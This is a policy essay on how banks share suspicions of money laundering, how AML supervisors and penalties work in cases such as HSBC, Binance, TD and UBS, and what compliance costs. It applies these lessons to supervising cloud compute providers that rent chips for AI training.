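A suspicious activity report (SAR) contains only what one firm knows. Suppose a fraudster persuades a retired couple to send $60,000 to his account at Bank A, moves the money to Bank B the same afternoon, and withdraws it in cash over the next week. The couple's bank sees them pay somebody new, Bank A sees money come in and go out, and Bank B sees a customer withdraw a lot of cash. Each bank could think of an innocent explanation, but anyone who saw all three banks' records would suspect fraud. Sidley's *Beyond AML* describes how one institution may see only one piece of a scheme.

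Banks send FinCEN millions of reports a year but seldom learn how they were used. In 2020, GAO noted that some banks doubted the BSA was worth its cost, given how little the government had published about law enforcement's use of the reports.

### Asking every bank about a suspect

Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets investigators ask thousands of financial firms at once whether they have dealt with a suspect. eCFR's *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions* and a fact sheet from FinCEN (2025) set out the procedure:

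1. The agency certifies in writing that it has credible evidence for suspecting a person or company of money laundering or terrorist activity. It supplies details such as an address and date of birth.
2. FinCEN posts the approved names on a secure website every two weeks.
3. Each firm searches for accounts the suspect has now or had in the past 12 months, and for other transactions in the past six months.
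4. Firms have two weeks to report a match, giving the account number or the date and type of transaction. Firms that find nothing do not reply.
5. The agency uses a subpoena or another legal demand to get the actual records from the firms that found a match.

In a laundering case, the agency must also certify that the case is significant and that traditional methods failed to find the information. Firms must keep the agency's request secret. They may consider it when deciding whether to keep a customer, but the rule does not require them to close the account. American banks may not pass the names to their foreign offices unless the request allows it, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

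In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects. FinCEN sent the requests to 13,887 firms and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. If every firm searched for every subject, about one search in 1,500 found a match.

The cost of these searches to firms is unclear. FinCEN's *Requirement for Information Sharing Between Government Agencies and Financial Institutions* estimates it at $67 million a year, assuming that each firm searches about 580 names a year and spends four minutes on each. FinCEN does not explain why it used so few names, when there were 6,883 in fiscal 2025. At four minutes each, those would take a firm 459 hours instead of the estimated 39. However, FinCEN believes that most names take far less than four minutes because the searches are often automated. Firms complained mainly about false matches, which are common when a request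 gives too few details about the suspect.

Of the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's awards that year, 14 had used section 314(a). Agencies presumably nominate their best cases, so the share among ordinary cases is probably lower.

### Banks that compare notes

Section 314(b) lets financial firms share suspicions with one another. In the example, Bank A could tell Bank B where the $60,000 came from in time for Bank B to refuse the withdrawals. Bank A must first file a yearly notice with FinCEN and check that Bank B has done the same. Under eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, the banks may use what they learn only to detect and report laundering or terrorism, to decide about an account or transaction, or to comply with AML rules. A bank that follows these conditions is protected from lawsuits over the sharing.

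Many banks doubted that this protection covered suspected fraud. In June 2026 FinCEN told them that it does, even if they have not first found laundered proceeds. According to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), banks may share information in real time and in any format, even with a bank that has no known connection to the customer. They still may not reveal a suspicious activity report (SAR) unless they are preparing a joint one.

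The new guidance may not hold up in court. In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, former bank regulator Daniel Stipano says that the statute's protection covers suspected laundering and terrorist financing rather than fraud itself, and that no court has tested it. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance.

More than 7,200 firms had registered to share information under section 314(b) in fiscal 2025, but only about 1,690 mentioned the section in a suspicious activity report (SAR). About 65,480 SARs, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned it. These figures understate how much firms share because they leave out any exchange that cleared a customer or stopped a payment without leading to a SAR.

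FinCEN also runs FinCEN Exchange, a voluntary program in which officials and firms meet to discuss particular threats. In July 2025, it held meetings in two Texas border cities about money from fentanyl. Banks can learn from such meetings which patterns matter to investigators. FinCEN lists the year's topics but gives no figures on what the meetings achieved.

### Britain's taskforce

In Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, police, regulators and companies work together on live investigations and general threats. The taskforce began in 2015 with 12 members and now has more than 200, including telecommunications and technology companies. The National Crime Agency's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships* credits the partnership with identifying over 10,000 criminal accounts in its first decade. It also says the partnership's intelligence led directly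 to more than 419 arrests and the seizure or freezing of over £250 million.

The NECC, the agency's economic crime center, reports that in 2025/26 the taskforce "directly or indirectly generated" 105 arrests and identified 326 new suspects and 1,638 new accounts linked to crime. Its reported total of £47.2 million combines money that investigators seized with money they only identified.

All these figures come from the agency that runs the taskforce, and none shows how many of the arrests police would have made anyway. The FATF, which is independent of the agency, praised the taskforce as an example of best practice in its 2018 evaluation of Britain. But it did not estimate the taskforce's effect by comparing similar cases with and without its help.

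A newer British project, Data Fusion, uses much more data. Eight banks supply account and transaction data, and a joint team of bank staff and police analyzes it. Between July 2025 and the NECC's 2026 report, the team sent more than 100 pieces of intelligence to law enforcement and more than 50 to banks.

### Singapore's watch list and the Dutch pool

MAS (2024), Singapore's financial regulator, launched a platform called COSMIC with six large banks in April 2024. It covers the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. A bank may share a customer's information only if the customer shows defined warning signs, which MAS keeps secret from the public so that criminals cannot avoid them. The 2021 proposal, described in Global Compliance News' *MAS proposes information sharing platform to prevent money laundering* (2021), had three kinds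 of message:

- **Request:** a bank asks another bank about a customer whose activity looks unusual.
- **Provide:** a bank with stronger suspicions warns other banks connected to the activity.
- **Alert:** a bank that has reported a customer and decided to drop it adds the customer to a watch list, which every participating bank must check.

When Singapore opened COSMIC, its platform for banks to share information about suspected financial crime, sharing was voluntary. The Monetary Authority of Singapore plans to add more banks and more types of crime by 2028. Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reports, without giving figures, that COSMIC has helped banks find suspicious networks and close a significant number of accounts.

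Five Dutch banks tried a more ambitious approach through a joint company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands. It combined their business customers' transactions, with names replaced by codes, and searched them for patterns that no single bank could see. In July 2024 the banks began to wind it down because they had concluded that it was incompatible with the EU's new AML regulation (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). O'Donoghue later wrote that the Dutch financial intelligence unit had called the decision "premature".

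The EU regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows partnerships among firms and, where appropriate, public authorities. But Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan* explains that members may share data only on higher-risk customers or customers they are assessing for higher risk. Supervisors must also check a partnership before it starts, according to Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*.

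The limit protects ordinary customers, but it also removes much of the reason for pooling. A launderer who divides money among five banks does so to look ordinary at each one, so perhaps none will have grounds to add him to the pool.

### Privacy, shared suspicions and competition

Pooling transaction data exposes many innocent people to leaks, and officials may later want the data for other purposes. The Dutch privacy authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, both objected to the looser test for joint monitoring in Dutch law. Section 314(a) is less intrusive because the data stay at the banks and the government receives only matches. Even so, one commenter on the program in 2025 thought investigators should need a warrant.

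Sharing can also spread one bank's mistake to others. If a bank wrongly puts a customer on a watch list, other banks may refuse her because of the listing, and each refusal may seem to confirm it. Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* reports that MAS advises banks against telling customers they are on the list, so she may never learn why she was refused.

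MAS tells banks not to rely solely on information from COSMIC, as Vixio's *Singapore Publishes Further Requirements For COSMIC Data Sharing* reports, and the EU regulation has a similar rule. Compliance is hard to verify because a bank can always say it reached its own conclusion. An independent reviewer who could see the list and remove wrong entries would protect customers better.

Competition law matters because firms that meet to discuss customers could also agree on prices or on whom to refuse. The limits on how banks may use shared information reduce this risk, as does letting each bank decide for itself whether to keep a customer. The risk is greater in computing. A cloud company with its own AI models could learn from another provider that a rival developer has rented 38,000 chips for three months, and guess when the rival's next model is due. Providers should therefore send such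 information to a government office rather than to each other.

### Finding one developer at four providers

A query like those under section 314(a) could detect a divided training run without a permanent database of every customer's computing. Take the developer that splits a run of 10^26 operations equally among four providers, training for about 22 days at each. On day 23 the second provider notices that the customer has uploaded terabytes of data and started training at once. The customer won't say whether it is continuing earlier work, so the provider reports it on day 33. The query could then work as follows:

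1. The government office certifies in writing why it suspects an unreported run above the threshold. The bank standard, credible evidence of a crime, would not work here because the training itself is legal.
2. On day 35 the office sends all large providers the names of the customer, its parent company and its directors, along with its registration number and the account that pays its bills.
3. Each provider searches its customers of the past 12 months. It has three days to report any match, with the chip-hours used on each type of chip. Providers without a match delete the query.
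4. On day 38 the office converts the chip-hours into operations and adds them up:
   - first provider: 2.5 × 10^25
   - second provider: 1.7 × 10^25
   - total: 4.2 × 10^25, or 42% of the threshold
5. The office tells all the providers to report any further use by this customer for the next 90 days. The total passes 50% on day 45 and 80% on day 72, even though the developer has moved to other providers by then.
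6. The office asks the developer to explain, and uses a separate legal demand if it needs detailed logs.

The fifth step goes beyond the usual bank query, which covers only past dealings unless the request is broader. The timetable also has to be shorter, because if the office posted queries every two weeks and gave providers two weeks to answer, the last replies could arrive on day 61, when 68% of the run would be complete.

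The query would miss a developer that rented through four shell companies, each with its own front man and bank account. False matches should be a smaller problem than in banking, because providers would search only their larger customers.

The main weakness is that the office never sends a query unless a provider notices something suspicious. Providers could instead use private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the names that several lists have in common without revealing the others. Each month they could compare their customers above the export threshold of 12 million TPP, and tell the office how much computing the shared customers had used. Most of these customers would be innocent, but the office would only have to add up their totals. The method needs consistent company identifiers, because two spellings of one name would not match.

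### What AI companies already share

AI companies already exchange information about attackers. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That November, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a spying campaign. The company said it had closed their accounts, warned the organizations affected and worked with the authorities.

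Technology companies also work with police on fraud. The NECC's 2026 report describes a case in which Microsoft gave British investigators intelligence about an Indian call centre whose staff posed as Microsoft employees. The investigators matched it with more than 100 victim reports and FBI information, and Indian police arrested two people. In March 2026 Britain announced an Online Crime Centre that will let technology, telecommunications and financial firms share data with the government and one another on a much larger scale.

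These exchanges concern hackers and fraudsters, not customers who may have done nothing wrong. American providers would need new legal protection to share those customers' computing totals. Section 314(b) does not protect them, because it applies only to financial firms with AML programs. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of cyberattacks and exempts that sharing from antitrust law. It would cover a hacker's IP address but not the chip-hours of a lawful training run. The act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress then revived it for only a few months at a time.

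The Stored Communications Act stops providers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but generally lets them give the same records, though not customers' files, to another company. It therefore allows the sharing most likely to help a competitor while blocking the safer option of having a public office collect the totals.

A compute law would have to authorize the query and exempt the answers from that act. It should protect providers from lawsuits for answering honestly, including claims that they broke a confidentiality clause, and forbid them from using a query for business purposes. If Congress also wanted providers to warn one another directly, it could allow them to share a short list of facts, such as a forged document or a false statement about ownership, but not prices, usage totals or plans to refuse a customer. The statute should include that list so that providers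 don't have to rely on guidance no court has tested.

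## Supervising the firms: fixed rules, judgement and penalties

A compute provider that has to check its customers, report suspicions and answer government queries may do all of it badly. The government therefore has to decide how much to leave to the provider's judgment, who inspects the work, and what happens to a provider that does it badly. Bank regulators have struggled with all three decisions.

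### One customer under two approaches

Under a rules-based approach, a firm takes the steps listed in law for every customer, whereas under a risk-based approach it puts its effort where it judges the risk highest.

A bank that follows fixed rules might collect the same documents from every business, review each file once a year, and question any transfer above $100,000. A two-person company in Miami that exports used phones to Dubai and receives about $400,000 a month from abroad would pass these checks if its papers were in order and its buyers paid in installments of $80,000. The dentist next door would go through the same checks and also pass.

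Used phones are small, valuable and easy to overprice, which makes them useful for moving drug money. A bank using the risk-based approach would therefore rate the exporter as high-risk and do little checking on the dentist. It would ask the exporter for shipping papers, compare some of its invoices with market prices and look at its account every month.

The second approach can free a lot of time. If the bank has 1,000 business customers and 4,000 staff hours a year, it can spend four hours on each customer by treating them equally. If it spends only two hours on each of 950 low-risk customers, it has 2,100 hours left for the other 50, or 42 hours each. But if it wrongly rates the exporter as low-risk, the exporter gets two hours instead of four.

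### Why the boxes stayed

The FATF made the risk-based approach the first of its 40 recommendations in February 2012. Countries have to assess their own risks and demand stronger measures where the risk is higher, and they may allow simpler ones where it is lower. Compliance staff are limited, and checking every customer the same way uses up their time on harmless ones. Strict document rules also shut out poor people who lack the documents.

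Many governments treated the new standard as a checklist. By 2022, 76% of countries had laws that satisfied most of the FATF's technical requirements, up from 36% in 2012, but the FATF still thought that all of them needed "more tangible progress", above all in putting the laws into effect. It criticized a "tick box" approach that "lacks focus on results", according to the news site FST. *FATF’s Progress Under President Elisa de Anda Madrazo*, by GCFFC, a coalition against financial crime, similarly argues that the global system has too often rewarded the mere existence of laws.

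Banks have their own reason to focus on paperwork. An examiner can quickly establish that a document is missing. To show that a bank misjudged a customer, the examiner has to argue about what the bank should have concluded from the facts it had, which the bank can dispute. A complete file therefore protects a compliance officer better than a good decision does. According to FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), banks and others who commented on an earlier proposal in 2024 feared that examiners would penalize them for moving resources away from low-risk customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation" among supervisors.

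On December 7, 2026, the FATF published key principles intended to end "ineffective box-ticking compliance" (Fox (2026), *FATF targets ‘box-ticking’ as Bermuda faces review*). Putting the risk-based approach into practice is also a stated objective of the FATF's British presidency, which runs until 2028 (FATF (2026)). Principles alone will probably do little, because the banks' incentives come from how examiners inspect them.

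### The American reform of 2026

On April 7, 2026, FinCEN announced a proposal meant to change the inspections themselves. It describes the proposal as a shift away from "check-the-box" compliance (FinCEN, 2026). Three federal bank regulators proposed matching rules the same day, and the Federal Reserve followed on July 7.

Under the April 2026 proposal, banks would have to assess the risks of their products, customers and locations, and direct more attention to the higher risks. Many already do so, but the explicit requirement would be new for banks. The assessment would have to consider national priorities, such as fraud and drug trafficking, where relevant to the bank. Congress requires FinCEN to update these priorities at least every four years, yet the proposal still relied on the June 2021 list. FinCEN acknowledged that the list does not specifically address some newer threats, including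 "pig butchering", in which a fraudster befriends victims online and talks them into fake investments.

The proposal's main change is to enforcement, where it separates the design of a bank's program from its operation. Regulators could act against a badly designed program much as they do now. Once a bank had a sound design, they could take significant action under the program rule only over a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. A clerk's failure to record a dozen addresses would not count, but monitoring software that missed a whole type of transaction probably would.

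FinCEN says it is not permitting "paper programs". For example, a bank's program would fail the design test if the bank learned from its own testing that a new kind of customer was high-risk but kept treating those customers as low-risk, even if its manual looked good. Examiners would still check whether the bank's use of staff matched its risk assessment, but they should not replace the bank's reasonable judgment with their own.

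Before taking a significant supervisory action, the other bank regulators would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice and consider its views. Bessent wants FinCEN to act as a "gatekeeper", according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. When weighing a case, FinCEN's director would give a bank credit for giving law enforcement useful information and for using AI effectively. These limits would not bind state regulators or affect criminal prosecutions.

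Lawyers disagree about how much the proposal would change. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) sees it partly as writing down an old policy, since FinCEN's director said in 2014 that the agency would bring civil cases over "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) points out that a bank must implement its program "in all material respects", a phrase the proposal leaves undefined. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions* says the consultation could even lead to more penalties, because FinCEN would see other regulators' planned actions and might join them. *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule*, from the consultancy K2 Integrity, expects much to depend on how supervisors apply the text.

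The reform was still a proposal in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. FinCEN plans for it to take effect 12 months after the final rule is issued, so banks are unlikely to have to follow it before late 2027.

Critics of risk-based rules fear that discretion will lead to laxity. A bank earns fees from its riskiest customers and also rates their risk. Small lapses can be the first visible sign of a large failure, and an examiner who can do little about them has less reason to keep looking. FinCEN answers that examiners could still comment informally, and that a bank that ignored their comments would risk a penalty. Two of the largest American cases, against HSBC and TD Bank, lend some support to the critics.

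### HSBC

From 2006 to 2009, HSBC's American bank gave Mexico its lowest risk rating, despite plenty of evidence of drug money there. As a result, it did not monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the American bank. Some brought cash to Mexican branches in boxes made to fit the tellers' windows.

Federal agents came across the accounts while following traffickers' money. The bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), already knew of many weaknesses. A Senate subcommittee found in 2012 that OCC examiners had raised more than 80 separate matters over about five years, but that the OCC took no enforcement action until 2010. It had dealt with the problems one at a time, and critics fear the same from a rule that sets isolated faults aside.

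In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.92 billion, about 9% of that year's pre-tax profit. Prosecutors filed charges but agreed to drop them if the bank kept to the terms of the agreement for five years. They prosecuted no HSBC executive, though the bank took back bonuses from some. A congressional staff report later found that senior Justice Department officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted a guilty plea, partly because the officials feared harm to the financial system.

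HSBC's American bank increased its full-time AML staff from 92 in January 2010 to about 880 by May 2012. An outside monitor watched the group for five years, and prosecutors dropped the charges in December 2017. But bank reports leaked to journalists showed that HSBC had moved millions of dollars for a Ponzi scheme in 2013 and 2014, after the settlement.

### Binance

Unlike HSBC, whose compliance program failed, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had hardly tried to have one. FinCEN found that Binance had never filed a suspicious activity report, although it had handled more than 100,000 suspicious transactions, some involving terrorist groups, ransomware gangs and sellers of child abuse material. American investigators relied heavily on employees' messages, including one in which a compliance employee joked that Binance should put up a banner inviting people who found it too hard to launder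 drug money.

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. As a private company it does not publish its profits, but a US derivatives regulator ordered it to give up $1.35 billion in illegally earned fees. It also had to leave the American market completely and accept monitors, one for five years.

The Binance case is unusual because the firm's founder and chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, went to prison. He pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective AML program, resigned, paid a $50 million fine and served four months in 2024. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, and the White House called the prosecution part of the Biden administration's "war on cryptocurrency". The pardon did not cancel the company's own guilty plea, but it makes the case a weaker warning to other founders.

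### TD Bank

TD's American bank kept its compliance budget nearly flat while its business grew. Between January 2018 and April 2024, its software did not monitor 92% of its transactions by volume, worth $18.3 trillion. These included most checks and domestic electronic transfers. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. The largest customer among them, Da Ying Sze, took sacks of cash to its branches and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The bank filed CTRs on his deposits, but more than 500 did not name him as the person making the deposit.

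As with HSBC, investigators identified TD by following launderers. TD pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3.09 billion, roughly a third of what its Canadian parent would have earned that fiscal year without the penalty. Prosecutors charged more than two dozen people involved in the schemes, including junior bank employees. They charged no senior executive, but the parent's chief executive retired earlier than planned.

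The OCC also barred TD's two American banks from growing beyond their combined assets of $434 billion. If they miss the deadlines for fixing their controls, the OCC can make them shrink by up to 7%. TD has since accepted outside monitors and sold assets to make room for new lending.

TD's penalty also shows how uneven enforcement is. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties on only three firms or groups, and nearly all of it came from TD. The other two were a cash-transport company and a California card club.

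### UBS Financial Services

On August 3, 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, the American brokerage of the Swiss bank UBS, $125 million for willful violations of the BSA. Morrison Foerster reports that it was the largest penalty FinCEN had ever imposed on a broker-dealer. It was FinCEN's second action against the firm, which had paid $14.5 million in December 2018. In the earlier case, the firm had failed to adequately monitor accounts that let brokerage customers move money much as they would at a bank.

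The second penalty was more than eight times the first, and still only about 1.6% of the UBS group's 2025 profit of $7.8 billion.

UBS was not the only one of the four to have had a warning:

| Firm | Penalty | Compared with profit | Earlier action over AML |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | $1.92 billion | 9% of the group's pre-tax profit | Agreement with regulators in 2003 to improve its controls |
| Binance | $4.3 billion | Profit not published | None comparable |
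| TD Bank | $3.09 billion | About a third of the parent's profit before the penalty | $37.5 million in 2013 |
| UBS Financial Services | $125 million | 1.6% of the group's profit | $14.5 million in 2018 |

### Whether fines change banks

The table leaves out banks that behaved better because of a fine, so it cannot show that fines fail in general. Researchers have studied larger samples, most of which cover penalties for all kinds of misconduct.

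Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how share prices reacted when British authorities announced penalties. The companies' reputational losses were nearly nine times as large as their fines, but only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors rather than third parties. The victims of laundering are usually third parties, such as people robbed or defrauded by a bank's customer, so reputational losses may add little to the fine.

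In *Financial Penalties and Bank Performance* (2017), Köster and Pelster examined 671 penalties against 68 listed banks between 2007 and 2014. Penalties lowered pre-tax profits but had no clear relation to profits after tax, because banks could deduct some of them. Banks with larger penalties had higher share returns, perhaps because investors were glad to see a case closed or had expected worse. But TD's shares fell by more than 5% on the day of its plea. Investors had known for months that a large fine was coming, so the growth cap may have been the bigger shock.

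Share prices are only indirect evidence of behavior. Gara and colleagues' study of inspections in Italy is more direct, and suggests that regular examination can improve a bank's reporting without a record penalty. No comparable study shows how a billion-dollar fine affects the behavior of the fined bank or its competitors.

A fine also deters a firm only if it expects the government to discover the violation, and employees often know first. FinCEN evaluated 198 new whistleblower tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025. It has proposed paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects because of their information, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*. A $1.3 billion penalty would bring an award of $130 million to $390 million. A compute law could offer similar awards at little cost, since the few people who run a provider's billing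 and monitoring systems would notice a missing report long before an examiner.

### Fixed rules and judgment at a compute provider

Some duties of a compute provider have a right answer that an examiner can check, while others depend on how well the provider reasons.

| Duty | Suitable approach | What an examiner would check |
|---|---|---|
| Count each customer's operations and report at the threshold | Fixed rule | Recalculate the totals from billing logs |
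| Verify registration, parent company and sanctions status | Fixed rule | Compare files with registries and lists |
| Answer a government query within three days | Fixed rule | Time stamps and a repeated search |
| Decide who really controls a customer | Judgment | Whether the provider followed up on contradictions |
| Decide whether a customer's explanation fits its usage | Judgment | Whether a competent engineer could have believed it |
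| Choose how closely to check a reseller | Judgment | Whether the riskiest resellers got the most attention |

FinCEN bases its reform on the belief that financial firms know their customers and risks better than the government does. That is plausible for banks after decades of practice. Compute providers have seen few proven cases of misuse, and officials may know more than providers about threats such as a foreign weapons program. Some providers also have a financial stake in their customers. The first version of a compute rule should therefore rely more on fixed duties, and later versions should leave more to providers' judgement once providers and their examiners have some experience.

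The "significant or systemic" test also works differently for compute providers. A bank handles millions of payments, so one missed payment is weak evidence of a flawed program. A provider with 100 large customers might have two that cross 10^26 operations in a year. If it fails to report one, it has missed half of the cases the rule was written to catch. The supervisor should act on every missed threshold report, even if it responds to an honest mistake only with an order to correct it. The "significant or systemic" test is better suited to duties that need judgment, provided that the provider recorded its reasons at the time.

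Writing down reasons can become a formality, and bank regulators recently told banks that they need not document each decision not to file a SAR. The burden would be small for a compute provider with 100 large customers instead of millions. An examiner could read every note and ask the engineer who wrote it to explain her reasoning.

### Who could examine the providers

The OCC permanently assigns teams of examiners to the largest national banks. A compute regulator could do the same, because a few companies own most of the world's AI chips. It would be harder to find examiners who can read usage logs and will accept a government salary.

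No existing American office has everything the job needs. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau has investigators and legal powers, but its work is mostly about goods and licenses. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has technical staff who test AI models, but it has no power to punish anyone. Bank regulators have some authority over cloud companies, because a 1962 law lets them examine firms that perform services for banks. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia, but the examiners were concerned with the safety of banks' data and had no reason to ask who was training an AI model.

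Congress could put the examiners in one office and let it borrow specialists from the other offices. FinCEN similarly leaves most examinations to the bank regulators and, for firms without a federal supervisor, to the IRS. This saves money, but the agency that writes the rules then depends on examiners who have other priorities, a risk that the OCC's record with HSBC illustrates.

The regulator could also use private auditors. Cloud companies that sell to the US government already hire accredited assessors to check their security. If the provider chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should assign the auditor and collect the fee itself.

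Examiners should also test the system in operation. *Global Shell Games* used researchers posing as customers, which revealed more than reading compliance manuals could have. A regulator could have a test company rent chips under a false description, or split a training job between two accounts with the same director, and see whether the provider notices. A few thousand chip-hours would cost less than $10,000 at the usual price of $2.50 an hour, so the regulator could afford a job that size every month.

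### Penalties that a very large provider would notice

Microsoft made a profit of $101.8 billion in the year to June 2025, enough to cover TD's entire penalty with about 11 days' profit. A court would have to fine Microsoft more than $30 billion to take the same share of profit that TD lost.

The penalties in existing law are far too small for the largest firms. The emergency powers act behind the Commerce Department's draft rule limits a civil penalty to about $380,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. The maximum for concealing a $205 million rental of 38,000 H100s would be about $410 million, or a day and a half of Microsoft's profit.

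What matters for deterrence is the gain from breaking the rule and the chance of getting caught. If a provider makes $60 million on the rental and has a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $600 million before honesty pays:

- $60 million ÷ 10% = $600 million

More frequent examinations would deter violations as effectively as a higher limit on fines. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine of $120 million would be enough. If a provider also owns part of the developer, its gain may be much larger than the rental profit, and no realistic fine may be large enough to offset it.

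A growth cap affects a large company differently, because the company loses more business the longer it takes to fix its problems. The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets at $1.95 trillion in 2018, after the bank opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and did not lift the cap until June 2025. Cloud companies are adding chips as fast as they can get them, so a ban on installing more would hurt them immediately. It would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, and might push them toward a provider with weaker checks. A narrower order could bar the provider from taking new customers above the reporting threshold until it passed an examination. The OCC capped TD's assets and can force the bank to shrink if it misses its deadlines, which gives the regulator a next step short of closing the business.

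Monitors are slower and less visible. HSBC's monitor could examine the whole group for five years, much longer than an ordinary inspection. In 2017 an appeals court kept one of his reports secret when a customer asked to read it. A compute monitor would need engineers on the team and a strict ban on working for the provider's competitors. Monitoring suits a provider that means to comply but has poor systems better than one that is lying.

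Misleading the regulator should carry its own penalty. In July 2026 the Swedish bank Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information from an investigation. Morrison Foerster stresses that the penalty was for the bank's lack of candor, not for the underlying AML conduct. A compute regulator needs the same power because it will depend heavily on what providers say about their own logs.

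Personal liability affects people whom a corporate fine barely affects, but regulators tend to impose it on the compliance officer. In 2014 FinCEN sought $1 million from Thomas Haider, the former compliance officer of the money transmitter MoneyGram. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. Fear of such a penalty gives an officer a strong reason to file defensively, and TD's compliance staff could not have doubled their own budget. A compute law should require the executive who controls the budget to certify each year that the reports are complete, with criminal penalties for knowingly false certification.

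Withdrawing a license is the most severe penalty a regulator can threaten, and the least credible against a very large firm. Since 1992, American regulators have been able to close a bank convicted of money laundering, yet no large bank has lost its charter that way. Compute providers have no comparable license. If Congress created one covering all cloud services, no regulator would dare to withdraw it from a company that also hosts hospital records and airline booking systems. A license limited to renting out large AI clusters would be easier to withdraw, because the provider's ordinary cloud business could continue. The regulator would still have to give customers on those clusters time to move.

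## What compliance costs and who loses service

Heavy penalties and close supervision make a firm more careful, but they also raise the cost of serving each customer. Once that cost exceeds what a customer brings in, the firm has a reason to refuse that customer, even an honest one. Banks have turned away money transmitters, charities and other banks partly for this reason. Compute providers could likewise turn away universities and small foreign developers.

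### What 11 banks spent

In a 2020 study, the US Government Accountability Office estimated what 11 banks and credit unions spent on Bank Secrecy Act compliance in 2018. It counted staff time, software and outside contractors, but not fines or overheads such as office space. The totals ranged from about $14,000 at a tiny credit union to about $21 million at one of the two largest banks.

Compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest institutions and about 0.6% at the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to represent the whole industry, but GAO notes that other studies found the same pattern. On average, the money went to the following items:

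| Item | Share of compliance costs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | 29% | $5 to $44 per new account |
| Reporting | 28% | $3 to $12 per CTR; about $300 to $18,000 per SAR |
| Audits, training and written procedures | 18% | About $14,000 a year for an outside auditor |
| Software and general contractors | 17% | $1,000 to $3.4 million a year for software |
| Other duties, such as searching for names the government sends | 9% | An hour or less per list with software, eight hours by hand |

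Most of the cost of suspicious activity reports (SARs) comes from alerts that don't result in a report. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs. Across the banks that kept separate figures, monitoring and investigation accounted for 83% of the cost, while filling in and filing the form accounted for 7%. A compute rule would therefore save providers more by reducing false alarms than by shortening the form.

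Small firms pay proportionally more because some costs hardly depend on the number of customers. A $14,000 audit is 1.4% of operating expenses for a credit union that spends $1 million a year, but 0.014% for a bank that spends $100 million. Small firms also gain less from automation. One credit union with seven trained employees searched its records by hand for every name on the government's lists. This took eight hours for each of the year's 28 lists, or 224 hours in total, and accounted for about a third of its compliance costs.

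The burden of compliance can shift business from small firms to large ones. In *The Weight of Compliance*, Agca, Slutzky and Zeume found that when the US enforced AML rules more strictly, small banks shrank and large ones grew in the counties most exposed to laundering. Total lending there did not fall relative to other counties, and small businesses, jobs and wages grew. Customers as a whole may therefore do well even as small banks lose business. However, comparing counties can't reveal harm that affected all of them equally.

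### Estimates for the whole industry

Totals for the whole industry are much less reliable. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites a 2024 survey that put the cost of AML compliance above $60 billion a year. This is probably the LexisNexis survey, which estimated $61 billion for the United States and Canada together. LexisNexis sells compliance software, and it produces such totals by asking compliance managers what their firms spend and scaling up the answers.

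*Turned Down for What*, an article on access to finance, cites LexisNexis's earlier estimate of compliance costs for American firms, which was $26.4 billion in 2018. Insured American banks had operating expenses of roughly $460 billion that year. Even if all of them had spent 2% on compliance, like the smallest banks in GAO's study, the total would have been about $9 billion. LexisNexis's estimate also covers other financial firms and a wider range of costs, but these would have to account for the remaining $17 billion.

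The British estimate looks even less plausible. *Debanked* (2024), from the IEA, a free-market think tank, uses LexisNexis's figure of £34 billion a year, twice what the paper says Britain spends on policing all other crimes. The £34 billion is about two-thirds of the estimate for the United States and Canada, whose combined economy is roughly nine times as large as Britain's. London's size as a financial center can explain only part of why the British figure is so high.

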